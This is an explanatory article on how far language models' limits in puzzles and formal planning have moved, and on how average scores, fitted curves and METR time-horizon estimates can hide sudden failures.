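In Blocks World, rearranging the blocks is easy, but finding the shortest way to do it can be extremely hard. Lawsen quotes an Apple prompt that asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the grader accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have attempted a harder problem than it needed to. The prompt in the current version of the Apple paper no longer asks for the shortest sequence.

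The amount of search can't fully explain the results either. Three pairs and a boat have at most 128 possible arrangements, while eight disks on three pegs have 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues warn against comparing sizes between puzzles, and they suggest that River Crossing may be rarer in training data. That seems doubtful for three pairs, which is an old riddle about jealous husbands with the characters changed. The models may have had trouble with the rule itself. In one attempt at the two-pair puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the constraint "is not clear to me".

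### What if the model writes a program?

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to a 15-disk Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while listing the 32,767 moves directly would take about 330,000 tokens. The test had too few trials to give a precise success rate. The same program works for any number of disks, so a model that writes it correctly does not start failing as disks are added.

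Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model understands the puzzle. They compare letting a model write one to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) also kept code tools out of its tests on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid, arguing that a search program would do the planning for the model. Without one, the models did poorly, and none solved a single puzzle in the tests where the prompt listed the legal moves at each turn.

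These arguments make sense for someone who wants to know what happens inside a language model, but they matter less to someone choosing a product. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why people should judge the model alone when even ChatGPT comes with a tool for running code. The programmer Simon Willison similarly wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that he cared whether models were useful today, and that they became more interesting when combined with tools.

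The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), treated the Apple results as further evidence that language models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data, and so won't lead to human-level AI by themselves. A model's ability to write a working Hanoi program doesn't refute this, because Hanoi is such a familiar exercise. A better test of tool use would be a new puzzle for which the model has to devise the program itself.

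### The April 2026 puzzle tests

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues ran the broadest later test, giving nine puzzles to six models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also been in the Apple study. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. The models had no tools, and a program checked each answer against the rules.

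| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All passed levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Checkers | Several failed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | Most became unreliable from level 2; Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up |
| Water jugs (measuring an exact amount with two jugs) | All passed levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
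| Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false values that meet a list of conditions) | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passed through level 6 |
| Graph colouring (giving linked points different colours) | Most did well up to level 3; only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate beyond it |
| Cryptarithmetic (replacing letters with digits to make a sum work) | Moderate to high pass rates overall |
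| Rubik's Cube | All passed levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed level 1, and none passed a higher level |

GPT-5 Pro did best overall, passing about 80% of the tests, and Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%. Averaged over all the models and puzzles, the biggest drop came between levels 3 and 4. But the ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. DeepSeek V3.2 passed Hanoi level 4, where GPT-5 Pro failed, but it failed early on several puzzles that GPT-5 Pro handled well.

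The individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern. Utsho and colleagues don't state how many attempts each model had at each level, and their results map marks each outcome as a pass, a fail or a "collapse" (an incomplete or unreadable answer). Each model may have had only one attempt per level. If so, a model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would pass or fail by luck, and a single result couldn't show the level at which its success rate falls.

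Some of the tests may also measure something other than what their names suggest. The Rubik's Cube prompt gives the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by undoing those turns in reverse order. This would explain why the cube had one of the higher pass rates despite its vast number of positions. Each Sudoku grid came as a string of 81 characters, so part of the difficulty may have been keeping track of the rows and columns. The checkers grader was slightly too lenient because it accepted jumps over pieces of the same colour.

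Utsho and colleagues expected a model using a real algorithm to decline gradually and one relying on pattern matching to collapse suddenly. The Tower of Hanoi results can't distinguish between the two, because a small, constant error rate can also produce a sudden collapse.

### How far have the limits moved?

Without tools, the clearest improvement is in River Crossing. Most of the models in the Apple study failed at three pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble only at four and five pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well through most of the levels in the April 2026 tests. On the Tower of Hanoi, models reached their limit at around eight disks in both 2025 studies. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 have since gone further than the other four models, but it is hard to say how many disks further because Utsho and colleagues describe their levels in general terms such as "deep recursion".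 Models using a program could already handle 15 disks in 2025.

All six models in the April tests are older than the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), in which models read a program and predicted what it would print, a task that resembles Apple's experiment with a supplied algorithm. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 93% of short cases and 77% of long ones. When asked for the values stored partway through the run, it was right 65.5% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 91.5%, 71% and 52.8% on the same three tasks.

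GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower with reasoning switched off, at 46.2%, 32.5% and 7.5%. The results show that late-2026 models can often correctly carry out a procedure they are given, but still make more mistakes when it gets longer. The tests used only two lengths, so they can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

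## How far have newer models moved the point of failure in planning?

The point of failure in formal planning has moved from tasks with a few blocks to tasks that need hundreds of steps. How far it has moved depends heavily on the kind of task and on whether a plan only has to work or also has to be short.

In a planning task, the planner is given a list of possible actions and has to find a sequence of them that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard machine-readable notation. The best-known kind is Blocksworld, a long-standing AI test problem in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The Blocks World puzzle in the Apple study was a later variant.

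Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give an example with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. Each action has conditions and effects. The hand can lift yellow off orange only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of yellow. Afterwards the hand holds yellow, and nothing is on top of orange. The shortest plan has four steps:

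1. Lift yellow off orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

A program can check any plan by carrying out its steps in order. It rejects the plan if the conditions for a step don't hold, or if the goal isn't true at the end. Without step 2, this plan would fail at "pick up orange" because the hand would still be holding yellow. GPT-4's answer had six steps because it also moved red from blue to the table. That plan is valid but not optimal, since a shorter one exists. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan.

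Words such as "stack" and "table" may help a model because its training data contains so much text about stacking things. To remove this help, researchers obfuscate the task by replacing every name with a misleading word or a random string. "Stack orange on red" might become "k7q x3 m9". The rules stay the same, so obfuscation doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the rules.

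Language models plan less well when familiar terms are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the terms that describe the blocks, a few at a time, in tasks that needed at most 12 steps. One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary terms to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from garbled or illegal actions.

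### From five blocks to twenty

The main PlanBench test has 600 Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks, and each task's shortest plan takes 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that such models were better at finding patterns than at simulating how actions change the world.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave the same tasks to newer models. The best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with the ordinary names, but no such model reached 5% when misleading words replaced them. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% with the ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings.

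The researchers then gave o1-preview 110 larger tasks with ordinary names. These had 6 to 20 blocks, and their shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. The model solved only 23.6% of them, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps. The 97.8% score alone gave no reason to expect this.

PlanBench is easy for some later models. In a 2026 update to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Blocksworld tasks with obfuscated names, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. These figures are rough, because the sample had only 50 tasks and another language model graded the answers. When that model graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by six percentage points.

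### What a total of 245 hides

PlanBench's tasks are too small to show where the strongest models fail. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (kinds of task) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a program checked its plan. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes for each.

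In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
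|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Miconic (carry lift passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
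| Sokoban (push boxes to their places) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Spanner task but only about a third of those in Rovers and Sokoban. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains, since without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201. If the best of the three classical planners had been used in each domain, they would have solved 253 tasks, more than any of the models did.

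Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In Sokoban, by contrast, one wrong push can trap a box for good, because the player can push boxes but can't pull them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found that separate underlying abilities explained models' answers to eight kinds of planning question better than one general ability did, which supports the idea that planning isn't a single skill.

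Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a task despite the random names, for instance identifying Sokoban from the rules for pushing boxes. It did so in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains. If recognition explained the high score, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. It even solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, but differences of a few tasks may be luck, since each model had only one attempt.

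### Where success falls as tasks grow

Corrêa and colleagues don't break their results down by task size, so the 34 Blocksworld tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved may not include the one with 477 blocks. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in Miconic, but a long plan doesn't necessarily take much planning. In Miconic, a lift can carry its passengers one at a time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks.

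For an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, results by size are available from Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. This Google DeepMind team built Blocksworld tasks in which the model had to dig certain target blocks out of their towers and stack them on one another. Moving a covering block to the table takes two steps, and so does placing each target after the first. With at most one target per tower, this gives a formula for the shortest plan:

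steps = 2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

In the simplest example with two targets, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 22 steps.

In the "Grand Challenge" test, the number of towers, their height and the number of targets all grew together. In the "High Towers" test, there were always 12 towers and one target, and only the height grew.

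| Test | Steps in the shortest plan | Tasks solved by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 22 to 422 | 15 of 15 |
| Grand Challenge | 502 to 1,284 | 1 of 18 |
| High Towers | 5 to 275 | 8 of 8 |
| High Towers | 301 to 619 | 5 of 8 |
| High Towers | 665 or more | 0 of 32 |

Performance on the Grand Challenge fell abruptly, and a constant error rate per step explains this poorly. If that rate gave a 50% chance of success at 480 steps, the chance of solving all 15 shorter tasks would be only 4%, and there should have been five or six successes among the 18 longer ones. Performance fell less abruptly in High Towers, where successes and failures were mixed over a wide range.

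Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the model reaches a limit on how much reasoning it can do. Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and failed attempts tended to be at the high end of the range. At that rate, a 500-step plan needs only about 23,500 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues report a limit of 65,536 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar limit for Gemini 3 Pro would matter at 500 steps only if something had already made the reasoning unusually long.

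The wording of the task also affected where the model failed. The researchers rewrote the same tasks as rules for detaching and reattaching points in a network, with no mention of blocks. In this form, Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge tasks, compared with 16 in the original form. It failed the easiest task, which needed 22 steps, but solved the hardest, which needed 1,284, so it can't have a fixed limit of about 500 steps.

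### Valid plans that waste moves

Every valid plan in the original Grand Challenge and High Towers tests was also the shortest possible. This is weak evidence of skill at finding short plans, because the obvious method gives the shortest plan when no tower holds more than one target. In another test, each tower held two targets, and Gemini 3 Pro had to alternate between towers. It solved 18 of the 50 tasks but found the shortest plan for only five. Its other valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues report that the classical planners failed much earlier, but they gave those planners only 60 seconds per task.

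Newer models show a wider gap between finding a plan that works and finding a short one. In October 2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on four-by-four sliding puzzles, some with fixed obstacles. It asked each model for the shortest complete solution in a single response, without tools.

OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced a valid plan in all 1,200 attempts, including for puzzles that need at least 60 moves. In 2025, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* found that models did poorly even on the three-by-three version.

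Most of the plans were longer than necessary. On puzzles needing 10 to 40 moves, Astra found a shortest solution 27% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable 5 and 10% for Opus 5.5. The number of extra moves grew with the length of the puzzle. When the shortest solution took 50 or 60 moves, Astra used an average of 71 extra moves, making its plans more than twice as long as necessary. A success curve for Astra would be flat at 100% and would not show these extra moves. They matter when each step takes time or money, as on a delivery route.

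The less capable models failed more often on longer puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 60% of the puzzles needing 10 to 40 moves and 10% of those needing 50 or 60. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84% and 64% of the same two sets. The longer puzzles also had more obstacles on average, so length may not be the only cause.

These results don't show that the strongest models can solve every board of this length. Cheng and Ling chose boards on which a shortest solution brings a tile closer to its final place with every move. Many sliding puzzles require moving some tiles away from their final places first, and the models might fail earlier on those.

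### Limits of a generation, or limits that moved?

Researchers have sometimes called a model's limit fundamental, and other models have then passed it. In *SokoBench* (January 2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues tested whether models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 could push one box along a straight corridor. Performance fell when the solution needed more than 25 moves, which they took to suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

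La Malfa and colleagues later tested models on corridors of length 90 to 100. GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out earlier, succeeded 78% of the time. The constraint therefore affected even models of the same generation differently. A corridor also tests counting more than planning, because the player only has to repeat one move the right number of times. Monti and colleagues suggest that small counting errors may explain the fall.

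*Planning with Transformers* by Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) offers evidence on whether the transformer design itself limits planning. They trained very small transformers to carry out a planning method one step at a time, while an external memory held the rest of the problem. These models solved over 99% of new Blocksworld tasks with up to 40 blocks. A version with a simpler memory solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The results show that a transformer can carry out an extremely long plan if it doesn't have to find its place in an ever-growing text. However, the researchers supplied the methods, and the training covered the same sizes as the tests, so the models neither invented a plan nor extended one to larger tasks.

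The evidence suggests that the limits reported between 2022 and early 2026 were specific to particular models and ways of using them, but it doesn't show that newer models have no limits. Gemini 3 Pro handled plans more than ten times as long as the ones o1-preview failed on, but still almost always failed beyond 500 steps in the Grand Challenge. The perfect scores from late 2026 come from one kind of puzzle, on favourable boards, with shortest solutions of no more than 60 moves. They don't show how those models would do on the large Rovers and Sokoban tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on.

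When classical planners failed in these tests, they ran out of time and returned no plan, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually returned an invalid one. One of its plans was obviously wrong because it had 16 steps for a task that needed 1,614. But on the first Grand Challenge task it failed, its invalid plan had the correct number of steps, 502.

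## Why do average scores and fitted curves hide sudden failures?

Average scores hide sudden failures when a model fails at different levels of difficulty on different kinds of task. Imagine ten kinds of task that a tester can set at any level of difficulty. A model always solves the first kind at level 1 but never above it, the second kind up to level 2 but never above it, and so on up to the tenth kind and level 10. It therefore solves all ten kinds at level 1, nine at level 2, and eight at level 3. Its average success rate falls steadily by ten percentage points per level, from 100% at level 1 to zero at level 11, even though its success rate on each kind drops from 100% to zero in a single level.

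A second, hypothetical model has no cliffs. Its chance of success is the same for all ten kinds of task, and falls by ten points a level from 100% at level 1. The two models have the same average curve and the same overall score of 55% across levels 1 to 10. At level 6, where both average 50%, someone whose work consists of the eighth kind of task could rely completely on the first model, while someone with the fourth kind couldn't use it at all. The second model would have a 50% chance of success on either person's tasks.

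The first model's average is smooth only because its limits are evenly spread. If eight of the ten kinds had failed just above level 5, the average would have dropped sharply there too. Real benchmarks often combine tasks whose limits are far apart, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's were across the eight planning domains.

### Running the same task twice

Running each task twice distinguishes the two models. At level 6, the model without cliffs succeeds in both runs 25% of the time, because every task is a coin flip. The model with cliffs succeeds in both runs 50% of the time, because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. In general, if the runs of a task are independent,

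P(both runs succeed) = p̄² + Var(p)

where p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is the variance of the success rate from task to task. Two models with the same average can differ only in the second term.

Repeated-run success, written pass^k, is the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but their six-run success rates are 1.6% and 50%, and the gap widens as *k* grows. A tester can estimate two-run success from six runs by counting pairs. A task with four successes has 15 pairs of runs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, which gives 40%. Squaring the success rate of four in six would give 44%, which is slightly too high.

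Repeated runs can't show why a model always fails a task. The task may be past the point where the model's performance collapses, it may require knowledge the model lacks, or its grader may be broken and reject every answer.

### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known success curve in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

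METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty parameter. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

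P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness. Success is 80% when (t/h)^b = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/b).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical steepness equivalent to a *b* of about 0.87. At that steepness, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and task length must increase roughly 25-fold for success to fall from 80% to 20%. Many published benchmarks give only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon *h* and the steepness *b*, so METR assumes the typical steepness for them. The resulting curve would look equally gentle for a model that failed abruptly.

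*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

### What a 50% success rate is made of

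A 50% horizon could describe a model that has an even chance on every task of that length, or one that always solves half of them and always fails the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two for GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

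If each of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, only 3% would have given the same result in all six runs. Differences in length don't explain the split either, because on a curve of typical steepness, GPT-5's success rate would be 59% on a 90-minute task and 44% on a three-hour one. The share of tasks it can solve every time may be somewhat smaller than a third, since a task with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

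Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of what makes a task hard for a model must therefore be something other than its length, unless runs of the same task resemble one another for a technical reason, such as a shared fault in the testing software.

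Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. They fitted one flexible curve for all the models and let the data determine its shape. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore lengthen a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes much more improvement.

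Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than the logistic curves by all twelve measures used. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different methods gave nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch matters more for understanding past progress than for assessing today's leading systems.

A fitted curve can also hide a sudden drop in one model's results. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study. It solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours and none of those that took two to four. METR's curve put its success rate at 80% for 15-minute tasks and 50% for 59-minute tasks. A curve through those two points predicts about 40% success at 90 minutes and 24% at three hours, which is too low before the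 drop and too high after it. The evidence that the drop is real is thin, because there were few tasks of these lengths and the 60% has a margin of 15 points either way, but someone who saw only the smooth curve would have no reason to suspect a drop at all.

### Does the chance of failure fall during a task?

Researchers have also used METR's curves to work out how agents fail. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest account, a constant hazard, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains, the 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

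P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the *p*^*n* formula with minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. That gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord thought the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic one, but didn't test this formally. The exponential curve fitted the results for people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different abilities.

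Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

P(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale *s* stretches the curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this likelihood falls much faster for people.

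In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably didn't have a half-life after all. Hamilton's result had changed his mind, because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the middle but a large one at the ends. Here are three curves that all give a 50% horizon of one hour:

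| Curve | 99% success | 80% success | 20% success | 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 4.1 hours | 11 hours |
| Logistic, b = 0.87 | 18 seconds | 12 minutes | 4.9 hours | 30 hours |

Ord estimates that the Weibull curve fitted to METR's data gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The results don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. He estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

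The conclusion that hazard falls during a task may result from averaging, the same problem as with the ten kinds of task. Suppose a model has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks, 25% on eight-hour tasks and 23% on nine-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single process would calculate a 29% chance of failing in the first hour and 9% in the ninth. The hazard appears to fall, even though it is constant on each task, because almost all the successes on the longest tasks come from the easier half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

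### Zhao's two-run test

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proved that a success curve alone can't show that the hazard falls within a task. Averaging tasks that each have a constant hazard can exactly produce any logistic curve of METR's form with *b* at or below 1, if the hazard differs suitably from task to task. Tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve. Zhao also fitted a Weibull curve to simulated results from tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, which by Hamilton's reasoning would indicate a steeply falling hazard.

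Repeated runs can help to separate these possibilities. Zhao's model gives each task a difficulty *Z* that doesn't depend on its length, and lets the hazard within tasks rise or fall according to a shape *k*:

p = e^(−Z·(t/s)^k)

The chance that two independent runs both succeed is *p* squared, which doubles the exponent. Doubling it has the same effect as multiplying the length *t* by 2^(1/k):

p² = e^(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

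Succeeding twice at a task is therefore exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same difficulty *Z* that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of *Z*, so it also holds for the average over *Z*. The two-run success curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k).

With a constant hazard (*k* = 1), requiring two successes halves the 50% horizon. With a falling hazard of *k* = 0.5, it divides the horizon by 4, and with a rising hazard of *k* = 2, by 1.4. If a model solves each task either every time or never, requiring a second success leaves the horizon unchanged. The closer the two curves are, the more sharply success falls on each individual task.

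Zhao applied the test to METR's public records of individual runs, which come in an older release of 170 tasks and a newer one of 228. In none of the main analyses did any model's 95% interval point clearly to a falling hazard. Zhao stresses that this is a failure to find such a fall, which isn't the same as evidence against it. Many of the leading models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, had intervals that pointed entirely to a rising hazard:

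| Runs or tasks used | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

If Zhao's model is right, GPT-5's average curve hides a much steeper fall in success. In the newer data, its single-run success rate falls from 80% to 20% over a 33-fold increase in task length. Zhao estimates 1/*k* for GPT-5 at 0.46, which implies that for tasks of any one difficulty *Z*, the same fall would occur over a 2.5-fold increase. If GPT-5 had to succeed twice, its 50% horizon would drop from 241 minutes to about 175, whereas a constant hazard would cut it to about 120. In a separate analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in a row shortened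 the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over models. A constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four.

These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent. Zhao used pairs from different batches because runs launched together may share a fault, which would bring the two curves closer and look like a rising hazard. A separate check for such links had little power to detect them.
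- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- The single-run curve is logistic.
- Decisions about which tasks to rerun or exclude had nothing to do with how the model did on them, and changes in the mix of tasks with length don't distort the comparison.
- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Zhao's test needs this only for conclusions about what happens during a task.

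If the last assumption fails, a *k* above 1 could mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard from the start, rather than that an agent's risk rises as it works. METR never tests one task at several lengths, so its data fit both explanations. When Sinha and colleagues lengthened a single simple task, some models' per-step accuracy fell.

The biggest reason to doubt the rising hazard is that, in the newer data, it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed with people. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to a constant hazard. Across all 20 models, the median 1/*k* was 0.66 for the full set of tasks and 0.78 for the timed ones. For tasks with estimated times it was 0.98, though only 13 models had enough data. Since both groups gave higher values than the full set, some of the apparent rise may come from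 pooling two groups that behave differently. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible causes, but hasn't established either.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Differences between tasks of the same length matter even more to someone who needs a high success rate. Suppose a model faces three equally common kinds of task. It always solves the first kind up to 6 minutes, the second up to one hour and the third up to ten hours, and never solves longer ones. For the second kind alone, the horizon is one hour whatever the required success rate. Averaged over all three kinds, the success rate is 100% up to 6 minutes, 67% from 6 minutes to one hour, and 33% from one hour to ten hours. The 50% horizon is still one hour, but the 80% horizon is 6 minutes.

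Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a model that lets a task's difficulty vary around the level expected for its length. This separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success across all tasks of that length. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by about a factor of ten. A statistician who does some work with METR replied under Moss's post that averaging across tasks was the right approach for 80% horizons.

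Moss also found that four shapes of long-term growth fitted METR's data equally well but led to different forecasts. With linear growth on his scale, models would reach a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033. With quadratic growth, they could reach it as early as July 2028.

In a January note, METR (2026) acknowledged that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks, because the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit short and long tasks separately. For example, a model might have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a 50% horizon of one hour and a 20% horizon of four hours. If a new version raises the 20% horizon to eight hours and leaves the 50% horizon unchanged, the curve must become flatter on both sides, and the 80% horizon falls to 7.5 minutes even if the new version is no worse at short tasks.

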